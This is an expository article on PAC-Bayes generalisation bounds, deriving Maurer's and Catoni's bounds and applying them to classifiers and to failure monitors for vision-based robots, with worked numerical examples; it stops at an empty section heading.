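# PAC-Bayes bounds on the error rates of learned classifiers and failure monitors

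## Error rates, samples and what a bound promises

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on how often a learned classifier will err on new cases, calculated from its error rate on its training sample. The limit holds with a confidence that the user sets in advance. It requires only that the training cases and new cases come independently from the same source, whose characteristics can be unknown. PAC-Bayes bounds are usually applied to image classifiers. A less familiar application is to failure monitors, which are classifiers that observe a machine during a run and warn if they predict that the run will fail. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) trained such monitors for a drone flying among obstacles and a robot arm picking up mugs, and used PAC-Bayes theory to limit their error rates.

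PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The idea goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), where Valiant called a class of concepts learnable if an algorithm can, with high probability and in a feasible number of steps, find a rule that is almost always right. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson extended this kind of guarantee to Bayesian methods in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (1997). McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999), having presented them at a conference the year before.

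### Four outcomes of an episode

Suppose an engineer tests a finished monitor on 10,000 episodes. An episode is one complete run of the system in one environment, say a single flight through a single arrangement of obstacles, and it counts as one data point however many camera images the monitor receives along the way. The episode fails or succeeds, and the monitor warns or stays silent. Farid and colleagues count a warning in a failing episode only if it comes before the failure, while one warning at any moment of a successful episode is enough for a false alarm. Some made-up counts:

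| | Episode fails | Episode succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor warns in time | 800 | 450 | 1,250 |
| No warning in time | 200 | 8,550 | 8,750 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The missed-failure rate is the share of failing episodes without a timely warning: 200 of 1,000, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful episodes with a warning: 450 of 9,000, or 5%. Both are conditional rates, since each looks at one class of episode and ignores the other. Dividing the same two counts by all 10,000 episodes gives the joint error rates instead, 2% for missed failures and 4.5% for false alarms. These add up to the monitor's overall error rate, 6.5%. (The conditional rates do not add up to anything useful.)

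What connects the two pairs is the class frequency, the share of all episodes that fail (here 10%) or succeed (90%):

$$\text{joint error rate} = \text{conditional error rate} \times \text{class frequency}.$$

The joint rate is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 for missed failures and 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 for false alarms. Dividing a joint rate by the class frequency gives back the conditional rate, but it also magnifies any uncertainty, especially when the class is rare. Here failures are 10% of cases, so an uncertainty of one percentage point in the joint rate of missed failures becomes ten points in the missed-failure rate.

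These rates are easy to confuse, partly because their usual names are so similar. In the robot paper, the "probability of false negative" is the joint rate and the "false negative rate" is the conditional one. The difference matters because a monitor that never warns would have an overall error rate of 10% on these episodes, not dramatically worse than 6.5%, but a missed-failure rate of 100%.

### Observed and true rates

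Every number so far applies only to the 10,000 episodes that the engineer happened to run. The true error rate is the probability that the monitor errs on a fresh episode from the same source. The theory uses a more general quantity, called loss, to cover other ways of scoring. The expected loss is the average loss over all cases the source could produce. If an error has loss 1 and a correct answer has loss 0, the expected loss equals the true error rate. $R(f)$ denotes the expected loss of a predictor $f$, and $\hat R(f)$ denotes its average loss on the sample.

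Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives the example of a classifier that always predicts "no rain" and errs on 38 days out of 100, though its true error rate might be 50%. For a fixed classifier, each case is like a toss of a biased coin whose bias is the true error rate, so the number of errors follows the binomial distribution. Hsu (2023), in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*, uses this distribution to describe how the observed rate scatters around the true one. If the monitor's true error rate is 6.5%, the observed rate in a sample of 10,000 episodes will typically differ from it by about a quarter of a percentage point.

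These bounds assume that the samples are independent. Langford calls this the only unverifiable assumption in his model, and concedes that his own example satisfies it imperfectly, although well-separated days come close. Robot experiments can violate it in many ways. If an engineer builds ten obstacle courses and flies a robot through each a thousand times, she has 10,000 flights, but for predicting performance on new courses her sample size is much closer to ten. The bound also applies only to data from the same source as the sample, so flights in still air give no bound on the error rate in wind.

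### The held-out bound

The simplest limit on a true error rate uses cases that played no part in the classifier's training. For a fixed $f$ and $N$ such held-out cases, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(f) \;\le\; \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

This is the Hoeffding form of the held-out bound. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives the short proof, which is worth following because PAC-Bayes proofs reuse its parts. Take any $s>0$ and $t>0$. The event that $R(f)$ exceeds $\hat R(f)$ by more than $s$ is the same as the event that $e^{tN(R(f)-\hat R(f))}$ exceeds $e^{tNs}$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the mean, for independent costs between 0 and 1:

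$$\Pr\big(R(f)-\hat R(f)>s\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tN(R(f)-\hat R(f))}\big]}{e^{tNs}}\;\le\;e^{Nt^2/8-Nts}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=4s$, where it equals $e^{-2Ns^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $s$ gives the square root in the bound.

For the monitor above, with $N=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the square root is 0.015, and the limit on the overall error rate is 8.0%. The missed-failure rate is estimated from only 1,000 failing episodes, so the same formula adds 0.048 to it, about three times as much.

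The Hoeffding form is convenient but somewhat loose. Because the error count is binomial, the limit can also be calculated without approximation. This exact binomial form gives the largest true error rate at which a count no higher than the observed one would still have probability $\delta$ or more. For the monitor, it gives about 7.1% instead of 8.0%. On the rain example, where Langford limits the true rate from both sides at 90% confidence, the Hoeffding form gives an interval from 0.26 to 0.50 and the exact form gives 0.30 to 0.47. The gap widens for good classifiers. With no errors in 10,000 cases and $\delta=0.01$, the exact limit is below 0.05%, while the Hoeffding limit is 1.5%.

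### What δ is a probability of

The confidence parameter $\delta$ is the largest probability, over the draw of the sample, that the bound fails. If many engineers each draw their own 10,000 episodes, test the same monitor and compute a limit, their limits will differ because their samples do, but the true error rate is the same for all of them. With $\delta=0.01$, each engineer has at most a 1% chance of computing a limit below the true rate. Once a particular engineer has her limit of 8.0%, it is either correct or not, and she cannot tell which from her data.

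If the sample was not one of the misleading ones, the monitor errs on the next episode with probability at most 8.0%. The parameter $\delta$ limits the chance of drawing a misleading sample, so $1-\delta$ is not the chance that the next episode goes well. Valiant used one parameter, $h$, for both limits, requiring his algorithms to reach an error of at most $1/h$ with probability at least $1-1/h$, but he remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. Later work separates them, which is useful because they affect the number of cases needed very differently. In the Hoeffding form, cutting $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the square root by only 1.4, while halving the square root takes four times as many cases.

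The 8.0% is also an average over the source, so the monitor could err on 40% of flights in fog if fog is rare.

### Choosing on the same data

Neither form of the held-out bound is valid if the engineer picks the classifier by its performance on the same cases used in the formula. The proof requires $f$ to be fixed before the sample is drawn. If $f$ depends on the sample, its losses on that sample are no longer independent draws with mean $R(f)$, so the proof cannot use Hoeffding's inequality.

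A bound that is reliable for one monitor named in advance can fail when the monitor is chosen for its score. Suppose 1,000 monitors each decide whether to warn by tossing their own fair coin, so each has a true error rate of 50%, and all are scored on the same 100 episodes. At $\delta=0.05$, the Hoeffding bound adds 0.12 to the observed error rate. For a single monitor named in advance, it fails only if that monitor makes 37 errors or fewer, which happens about six times in a thousand. With 1,000 monitors, the probability that at least one makes so few errors is above 99%, and an engineer who keeps the best scorer will then keep one of these. The best scorer typically makes about 34 errors, which gives an upper bound of about 46% on an error rate that is actually 50%. The exact binomial bound is tighter, so it fails even more often.

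The fix is to require the bounds to hold for all candidates at once. The chance that at least one of $M$ bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate chances (the "union bound"), so each candidate's bound is allowed a failure probability of $\delta/M$, and $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the formula becomes $\ln(M/\delta)$. For the coin-tossers, the added term rises to 0.22 and the winner's limit rises to 56%, so the bound holds again. Alquier describes $\ln M$ as the increase that comes from having to learn which of the $M$ predictors is best.

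The shares need not be equal. An engineer who expects some classifiers to do well can give them more of $\delta$, as long as she fixes the shares before seeing the sample. If classifier $f$ gets the share $P(f)$ and all shares sum to 1, this adds $\ln(1/P(f))$ to the log term in its bound. When Langford treats his 100 days as training data and gives "no rain" a share of 0.1, the square-root interval widens only from 0.26–0.50 to 0.22–0.54.

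The penalty for a classifier's low probability makes the bound useless for neural networks. Their weights are real numbers, so there are infinitely many candidates, and a continuous distribution gives each network probability zero and therefore an infinite penalty.

### Randomised predictors and KL divergence

PAC-Bayes theory gets around this by replacing the single network with a randomised predictor. This is a probability distribution $Q$ over predictors, from which a new predictor is drawn for each use. For a monitor, one use is one episode. In their tests, Farid and colleagues drew a network at the start of each run and kept it throughout. The expected cost, $R(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}[R(f)]$, is an average over the draw of the predictor as well as over the source, and the training cost $\hat R(Q)$ averages the sample cost over $Q$ in the same way. A bound on $R(Q)$ therefore applies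 to the average over $Q$, and some individual networks may have an expected cost above it.

$Q$ is called the posterior because the engineer chooses it after seeing the sample. The prior, $P$, is the distribution she fixed beforehand, and it plays the role of the shares above. Both terms come from Bayesian statistics, but the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule. The prior need not express anybody's beliefs, which is why Langford keeps the word in quotation marks. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, stresses that the guarantee does not depend on the prior being true. A poor prior loosens the bound without invalidating it, but the bound is no longer valid if the engineer has adjusted the prior to the same sample. Farid and colleagues trained the drone monitor's prior on 10,000 environments and used a separate 10,000 for the posterior and the bound.

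The price of moving from $P$ to $Q$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For finitely many predictors,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\sum_f Q(f)\,\ln\frac{Q(f)}{P(f)}.$$

Suppose $Q$ is a fair coin and $P$ is a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. Heads contributes $0.5\ln(0.5/0.25)=0.347$ to the divergence, tails contributes $0.5\ln(0.5/0.75)=-0.203$, and the sum is 0.144. With the coins swapped, the terms are $0.25\ln(0.25/0.5)=-0.173$ and $0.75\ln(0.75/0.5)=0.304$, which sum to 0.131. The divergence is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is never negative, it is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and it is infinite if an event has positive probability under $Q$ but zero probability under $P$.

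The coin calculation applies to classifiers because their errors behave like coin tosses. Langford proves that a classifier with true error rate $p$ has an observed error rate of $q<p$ or lower on $N$ cases with probability at most $e^{-N\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)}$, where $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is the divergence between coins with biases $q$ and $p$. The 0.131 just computed is this divergence for $q=0.25$ and $p=0.5$, so a classifier with a true error rate of 50% will make 25 or fewer errors in at most about two in a million samples of 100 cases.

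The PAC-Bayes theorem replaces the $\ln M$ of the union bound with the divergence, which includes $\ln M$ as a special case. Let $P$ give equal weight to the 1,000 monitors. A posterior that puts all its weight on one monitor has a divergence of $\ln 1000=6.9$, the same as $\ln M$. A posterior spread evenly over the 500 best has a divergence of only $\ln 2=0.7$. If many predictors do about equally well, drawing one of them at random gives a much smaller divergence than always using the best, with little increase in error. For continuous distributions, the sum in the divergence becomes an integral, which can stay finite for networks with real-valued weights.

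## How training cost plus a complexity term limits expected cost

The PAC-Bayes theorem relates two gaps. The first is the divergence between the prior $P$ and the posterior $Q$, which the engineer can calculate because she chose both. The second is the gap between the training cost $\hat R(Q)$ and the expected cost $R(Q)$, which she cannot calculate because she does not know $R(Q)$. The theorem limits the second gap by means of the first. It treats the two costs as the biases of two coins and compares them with the coin divergence, in lower case to keep it apart from the divergence between $P$ and $Q$:

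$$\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)=a\,\big[\ln a-\ln b\big]+(1-a)\,\big[\ln(1-a)-\ln(1-b)\big].$$

Langford and Seeger introduced this version of the theorem in 2001, and Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, gave it the form that most later papers use. (His note first appeared in 2004.) Let every cost lie between 0 and 1, let the sample consist of $N\ge 8$ independent cases, and let the engineer fix $P$ without looking at them. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

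$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big)\;\le\;K,\qquad K=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{N}.$$

The inequality holds for every posterior at once. The engineer can therefore study the sample, try a hundred posteriors and keep the one she likes best, all with the same $\delta$. She does not have to divide $\delta$ among the candidates, as she did with the union bound, because the KL divergence already accounts for the choice.

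### The proof

Like the proof of the held-out bound, this proof takes an exponential, bounds its mean, and applies Markov's inequality. Two extra steps extend the argument from one predictor to a distribution over predictors.

It starts with a single predictor $f$ that does not depend on the sample. The quantity $e^{N\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(f)\|R(f))}$ is 1 when the sample gives exactly the true error rate, and it is enormous when the sample is badly misleading. Misleading samples are so rare, though, that the mean stays small. Maurer proves that

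$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[e^{N\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(f)\|R(f))}\Big]\le 2\sqrt N,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_S$ is the average over the draw of the sample. To see where this comes from, suppose each cost is 0 or 1 and the true error rate is $p$. The probability of $k$ errors is $\binom Nk p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$. If there are $k$ errors, the exponential equals $(k/N)^k(1-k/N)^{N-k}$ divided by $p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$. Multiplying the two makes $p$ cancel, so the mean is

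$$\sum_{k=0}^{N}\binom Nk\Big(\frac kN\Big)^k\Big(1-\frac kN\Big)^{N-k}.$$

Each term is the probability that $N$ tosses of a coin with bias $k/N$ give exactly $k$ heads. The terms near the middle are about $0.8/\sqrt N$, those near the ends are larger, and the sum is roughly $1.25\sqrt N$. Maurer uses the simpler upper limit $2\sqrt N$. For costs strictly between 0 and 1, he replaces each cost with a 0-or-1 variable of the same mean. This cannot lower the average of the exponential, because the exponential is a convex function of the costs. The limit does not depend on $p$, so it applies to both good and bad predictors, and the proof can average over them.

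The second step does the mixing. Averaging the inequality over predictors drawn from the prior, and then swapping the order of the two averages, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P}\Big[e^{N\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(f)\|R(f))}\Big]\le 2\sqrt N.$$

This step needs the prior $P$ to be independent of the sample, because the swap works only if $P$ is the same for every sample. If the engineer adjusted $P$ to the sample, $P$ would favour predictors that happened to look good on that sample. The limit on the mean would not apply to those predictors, because it holds for an $f$ fixed before the sample is drawn.

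Once the sample is drawn, the inner average over $P$ is a single non-negative number that does not depend on the posterior. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds $2\sqrt N/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. The bound's entire failure probability comes from this step, which Maurer considers the loosest in the proof.

The posterior comes in through a change of measure, which turns an average over $P$ into a statement about averages over $Q$. For any function $h$ of the predictor and any $Q$,

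$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}[h(f)]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P}\big[e^{h(f)}\big].$$

Alquier traces this lemma to Kullback for finite sets of predictors and to Donsker and Varadhan in general. Its proof takes one line. Let $P_h$ be the prior reweighted in proportion to $e^{h(f)}$. Substituting it into the definition of the divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_h)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)-\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}[h(f)]+\ln\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P}\big[e^{h(f)}\big],$$

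and a divergence is never negative. Now set $h(f)=N\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(f)\|R(f))$. If the sample is not one of the misleading ones that Markov's inequality sets aside,

$$N\,\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\big[\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(f)\|R(f))\big]\le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt N}{\delta}.$$

The bound holds for every posterior because the lemma involves no chance and holds for all distributions $Q$ simultaneously. A sample that is good for one posterior is therefore good for all of them.

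The left side is an average of divergences, while the theorem bounds the divergence between averages. The coin divergence is jointly convex in its two arguments, so Jensen's inequality gives $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(Q)\|R(Q))\le\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}[\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(f)\|R(f))]$. Dividing by $N$ completes the proof.

The least intuitive part of the result is the $\ln(2\sqrt N)$. An earlier version of the theorem had $\ln(2N)$ instead, and $N-1$ in the denominator. With $N=10{,}000$, Maurer's improvement turns a limit that could fail once in 100 samples into one that fails less than once in 10,000, though he describes it as unspectacular. He also shows that for costs of 0 or 1 the mean of the exponential is at least $\sqrt N$, so removing the term altogether would require a different kind of proof.

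### From the theorem to a usable limit

The theorem does not yet have the form "expected cost is at most such-and-such". The most direct way to get there is the kl inverse, the largest true error rate compatible with the observed one:

$$R(Q)\;\le\;\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\big(\hat R(Q)\,|\,K\big)=\sup\{b\in[0,1]:\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(Q)\|b)\le K\}.$$

The value of $b$ at which $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(Q)\|b)$ reaches the complexity term has no closed formula. A computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval, because $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(Q)\|b)$ increases with $b$ above the training cost. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), who trained robot controllers with PAC-Bayes bounds, instead treat the calculation as a small convex optimisation problem. They point out that Newton's method, which earlier papers had used, is not generally guaranteed to converge to the right answer.

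Suppose an engineer has 10,000 cases, a posterior with a KL divergence of 5 from the prior, a training cost of 0.10 and $\delta=0.01$. The log term is $\ln(2\times100/0.01)=9.90$, so $K=(5+9.90)/10{,}000=0.00149$. The largest $b$ with $\mathrm{kl}(0.10\|b)\le0.00149$ is about 0.117. With 99% confidence, then, the expected cost is at most 11.7%. (The inequality works in the other direction too. On the same samples, the expected cost is also at least 8.4%.)

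A simpler limit follows from Pinsker's inequality, which for two coins reads $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)\ge2(a-b)^2$. Combined with the theorem, it gives $2(R(Q)-\hat R(Q))^2\le K$, and solving for $R(Q)$ gives the additive form:

$$R(Q)\;\le\;\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The square root is the complexity term, which the robotics papers call the regulariser. In the example it is 0.027, and the limit is 0.127. The constants have improved since McAllester's first bound for general sets of predictors. As Alquier states it, that bound adds $\ln(1/\delta)+\frac52\ln N+8$ to the divergence and divides the sum by $2N-1$ inside the square root, which would give a limit of 0.145 here.

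The additive form is easy to read but, like the Hoeffding form of the held-out bound, looser than necessary for good classifiers. If $a$ and $b$ are close, the coin divergence is roughly $(a-b)^2/(2a(1-a))$, which equals Pinsker's $2(a-b)^2$ at $a=0.5$. The additive form therefore treats all errors as if they were as variable as tosses of a fair coin. The error count of a classifier that errs on one case in ten varies much less, and the difference is greatest for a classifier that makes no errors. With a training cost of 0, $\mathrm{kl}(0\|b)=-\ln(1-b)$, so the kl inverse is $1-e^{-K}$, which is about 0.0015. The additive form still adds its 0.027 and gives a limit 18 times as high. With no training errors and a fixed divergence, the kl inverse shrinks nearly in proportion to $1/N$, while the additive limit shrinks only like $1/\sqrt N$.

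A third version keeps a closed formula and most of the accuracy. It uses a refined Pinsker inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)\ge(b-a)^2/(2b)$ for $b\ge a$. Inserting this into the theorem leaves a quadratic inequality in $\sqrt{R(Q)}$, whose solution is

$$R(Q)\;\le\;\Big(\sqrt{\hat R(Q)+K/2}+\sqrt{K/2}\Big)^2.$$

Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer (2021), in *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries*, write the bound as $(\sqrt{C+R}+\sqrt R)^2$, where their $C$ is the training cost and $R$ is $K/2$, the expression under the root in the additive form. In the example, this bound is 0.119.

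García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks*, compare these forms and add two of their own. They note that the quadratic form beats the additive one only when the bounded error rate is below 1/4. Their first new bound multiplies $K$ by $1-\hat R(Q)$ in the quadratic form, which makes it tighter everywhere except at a training cost of 0, where nothing changes. Their second is $\hat R(Q)+K+\sqrt{2\hat R(Q)K}$, which suits very low training costs. Here are all five limits for the same $K=0.00149$ and three different training costs:

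| Form | Training cost 0 | Training cost 0.10 | Training cost 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| kl inverse | 0.0015 | 0.117 | 0.427 |
| Additive | 0.0273 | 0.127 | 0.427 |
| Quadratic | 0.0030 | 0.119 | 0.436 |
| Quadratic with $K(1-\hat R)$ | 0.0030 | 0.118 | 0.428 |
| $\hat R+K+\sqrt{2\hat RK}$ | 0.0015 | 0.119 | 0.436 |

None of the closed formulas gives a tighter bound than the kl inverse, since each comes from weakening the same theorem. There is little reason to report anything but the kl inverse bound as a final certificate. The closed formulas are useful mainly during training, when an optimiser needs a differentiable function.

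### Catoni's bounds

A different family of bounds has no $\ln(2\sqrt N)$ but has a parameter to choose. Alquier builds his tutorial around the simplest of them, due to Catoni. For any $\lambda>0$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

$$R(Q)\;\le\;\hat R(Q)+\frac{\lambda}{8N}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

The proof is the one above with $\lambda(R(f)-\hat R(f))$ in the exponent and Hoeffding's inequality in place of Maurer's limit. For the running example, the best $\lambda$ is about 877 and gives a limit of 0.122, which is better than the additive form. But the best $\lambda$ depends on the divergence, which the engineer learns only after training, and a bad guess gives a much looser limit, such as 0.197 with $\lambda=100$.

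She cannot try many values and keep the best, for the same reason that she cannot pick a monitor by its score. But she can choose a short list of values beforehand and divide $\delta$ among them. With ten values spaced by factors of $e$, from 1 to about 8,100, $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(10/\delta)$. This adds $\ln 10$, which is less than the $\ln(2\sqrt N)$ that she saves. In the example, the best of the ten gives 0.125.

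Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, has a sharper version:

$$R(Q)\;\le\;\frac{1-\exp\!\big(-\frac{\lambda}{N}\hat R(Q)-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}\big)}{1-e^{-\lambda/N}}.$$

With the same list of ten, this gives 0.116 in the example, slightly below the 0.117 from the kl inverse. So Maurer's form is not always the tightest, though it is more convenient because it has nothing to tune.

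For a given $\lambda$, the posterior that minimises the simpler bound is the Gibbs posterior, which weights each predictor in proportion to $P(f)\,e^{-\lambda\hat R(f)}$. With $\lambda=877$ and equal prior weights, a predictor that makes 10 more errors than the best one on 10,000 cases gets 42% as much weight, and one that makes 100 more gets almost none. The Gibbs posterior concentrates on the predictors with the lowest training cost as $\lambda$ grows, and approaches the prior as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

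Catoni's approach also gives a bound for a single predictor drawn from $Q$ and used permanently. Ghoddousi Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2024), in *A PAC-Bayesian Framework for Optimal Control with Stability Guarantees*, use this bound because they want to install one controller in a machine, and combining the actions of all the controllers in the posterior would be impractical. The bound replaces the KL divergence with $\ln(Q(f)/P(f))$ for the $f$ drawn (a ratio of densities if the distributions are continuous). The probability $1-\delta$ then covers the draws of both the sample and the predictor, so an unlucky draw from $Q$ can also make the bound fail. The engineer must fix her rule for choosing $Q$ before she draws $f$, because if she could revise $Q$ after seeing $f$, she could make the ratio as favourable as she liked.

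### Training by minimising the bound

Because the theorem holds for every posterior, an engineer can choose the one that minimises the bound. Ordinary training only lowers the training cost, whereas minimising the bound also limits how far the posterior moves from the prior.

For a neural network, the usual choice is to give each weight its own normal distribution. The posterior for weight $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $s_i$, the prior has mean $\mu_{0,i}$ and variance $s_{0,i}$, and the weights are independent of each other. The divergence then has a closed form:

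$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac12\sum_i\left[\frac{(\mu_i-\mu_{0,i})^2}{s_{0,i}}+\frac{s_i}{s_{0,i}}-1-\ln\frac{s_i}{s_{0,i}}\right].$$

Moving the mean of one weight by one prior standard deviation adds 0.5 to the divergence. Halving the weight's standard deviation adds 0.32, and fixing the weight exactly, with a standard deviation of zero, makes the divergence infinite. The optimiser therefore leaves the weights as loosely specified as the task allows. It can do this without raising the training cost much only where networks with slightly different weights perform about equally well.

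Majumdar and colleagues minimise the additive form by stochastic gradient descent. In each step, their algorithm draws a vector $\xi$ of independent standard normal numbers and sets every weight to $w_i=\mu_i+\sqrt{s_i}\,\xi_i$. It evaluates the resulting network's cost on the sample, adds the complexity term, and adjusts every $\mu_i$ and $s_i$ slightly to lower the total. The algorithm works with $\ln s_i$ instead of $s_i$ to keep the variances positive.

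This needs a cost that changes smoothly with the weights, and an error count does not. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every decision as it was, so the gradient of the 0-1 cost is zero almost everywhere. During training, the algorithm therefore uses a differentiable surrogate, such as cross-entropy, which penalises a classifier according to how little probability it gives to the correct answer. The certificate does not use the surrogate. Once training has finished, Majumdar and colleagues freeze the posterior, measure its training cost with the original cost function and insert this into the kl inverse. The theorem does not depend on how the engineer found $Q$, so a poor surrogate or an optimiser that stops early can give a disappointing certificate but not an invalid one. (With normally distributed weights, the training cost is itself an average that the engineer can only estimate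 by drawing networks, and the certificate has to allow for this.)

Which form of the bound makes the best training objective is a separate question from which gives the tightest certificate. Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvári (2019), in *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, turned the quadratic form into a training objective for networks. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, set it against the classic additive objective that Dziugaite and Roy had used, and García-Pérez and colleagues report that it did much better. The reason they give is that the optimiser only responds to the direction of the gradient. What counts, then, is the exchange rate between training cost and divergence implied by each formula. They also show that the kl inverse needs no replacement, since it has a usable gradient even though it has no formula. If $b$ is the limit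 for a training cost $a$, then

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial K}=\Big(\frac{1-a}{1-b}-\frac ab\Big)^{-1},\qquad \frac{\partial b}{\partial a}=\frac{\partial b}{\partial K}\Big(\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}-\ln\frac ab\Big).$$

In the running example, these expressions weight one extra unit of KL divergence the same as 5.6 extra errors among the 10,000 cases. The additive form would weight it the same as 9.2 errors, and the quadratic form the same as 6.3. Minimising the additive form would therefore rule out changes that remove seven errors but add one unit of divergence, even though they would lower the final certificate.

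A more accurate objective can perform worse in practice, because replacing errors with a surrogate changes how training cost is weighed against complexity. García-Pérez and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, with cross-entropy as the surrogate. The certified error rate was 0.425 with the quadratic objective, 0.356 with the gradient of the kl inverse, and 0.335 with the formula $\hat R+K+\sqrt{2\hat RK}$. The kl inverse balanced the two terms correctly for cross-entropy but not for errors. Cross-entropy and error were nearly proportional on this task, so the team estimated their ratio during training and used it to rescale the gradient. With this correction, the kl inverse gave the lowest certified error rate, 0.325, and the quadratic objective improved to 0.345.

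They also tried a cruder remedy that other researchers had long used without much justification. They multiplied the divergence in the training objective by a constant and tuned the constant by trial and error. All three objectives then reached 0.315, which suggests that the choice of formula matters less than finding the right balance between training cost and divergence. The tuning is legitimate as long as the certificate uses the full divergence, because each setting of the constant produces another posterior, and the theorem covers all posteriors.

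If there are only finitely many predictors, no surrogate is needed. Let $c_j$ be the average cost of predictor $j$ on the sample, and let the posterior give it probability $q_j$. The training cost is then $\sum_j c_jq_j$, which is linear in the unknown probabilities even if each $c_j$ is a plain error rate. The square root in the additive form still gets in the way, since it can spoil convexity. Majumdar and colleagues get around this by fixing the size of the complexity term at some value $t$. This leaves the problem of minimising a linear function subject to

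$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le 2Nt^2-\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta),$$

and standard software for convex optimisation can find the global minimum. Repeating the calculation for values of $t$ between 0 and 1 then gives the best posterior overall, up to the fineness of the search. Gradient descent on a network offers no such assurance.

### Learning the prior from separate data

The theorem allows any prior chosen without using the sample, but most priors are useless for a network of realistic size. Suppose a network has a million weights, the prior is centred on their random starting values, and training moves each weight by only a tenth of a prior standard deviation. Each weight adds 0.005 to the divergence, for a total of 5,000. With 20,000 cases, a training cost of 0.10 and $\delta=0.01$, the kl inverse gives a limit of about 0.42. Widening the prior would reduce the divergence these moves add, but typical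 networks drawn from a wide prior are bad classifiers, so the posterior would have to be narrower than the prior, which also adds to the divergence.

The common solution is to divide the data. The engineer trains a first set of weights on one part, centres the prior on them, and uses only the other part for the posterior and the bound. The proof still holds because it requires only that the prior be independent of the $N$ cases in the bound, and the two parts are independent of each other. The engineer can therefore train the prior by any method, without tracking how closely she fitted it to the first part. However, the $N$ in the formula counts only the second part.

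Using some of the data for the prior usually loosens the limit only slightly. If the engineer in the example uses half of her 20,000 cases for the prior and this reduces the divergence from 5,000 to 5, her limit falls from 0.42 to 0.117 at the same training cost. If she had an equally good prior without using any data, she could use all 20,000 cases for the bound, and the limit would be 0.112. The limit falls so far from 0.42 because the prior starts near a good solution, so the posterior barely has to move. Farid and colleagues follow this logic when they split the drone data evenly.

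The prior must not depend on the cases in the second part, which are used to compute the bound. If the engineer computes the bound for several prior widths and reports the lowest result, she has used those cases to choose the prior. She can correct for this by listing the widths in advance and dividing $\delta$ among them.

Gurgen and colleagues combine a trained prior with the finite-set method. They first train a normal distribution over the weights of a motion planner on one set of environments. They then draw $m$ planners from this distribution to form the finite set, and their new prior gives each planner probability $1/m$. They use a second set of environments to choose the posterior over these planners, by convex optimisation of the quadratic form. The divergence cannot exceed $\ln m$, however many weights each planner has. The drawback is that the posterior can only redistribute probability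 among the $m$ planners, so the second stage cannot help if none of them is good.

García-Pérez and colleagues leave trained priors out of their study because of a more general objection. They argue that on harder image-classification tasks, nearly all of the learning happens in the first stage. They cite experiments by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues in which the posterior barely diverged from the prior and performed no better. A posterior equal to the prior is just a randomised predictor trained on one part of the data and tested on the other. The theorem still holds in that case, but a held-out bound would also apply, without the $\ln(2\sqrt N)$ term. The PAC-Bayes calculation is worth the extra trouble when the second part of the data still improves the predictor, because those cases then serve for both learning and certification. However, large networks can hardly do without a trained prior.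 The same researchers report that without one, networks of nine or more layers still get vacuous bounds.

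## From single examples to whole episodes: bounding a monitor's error

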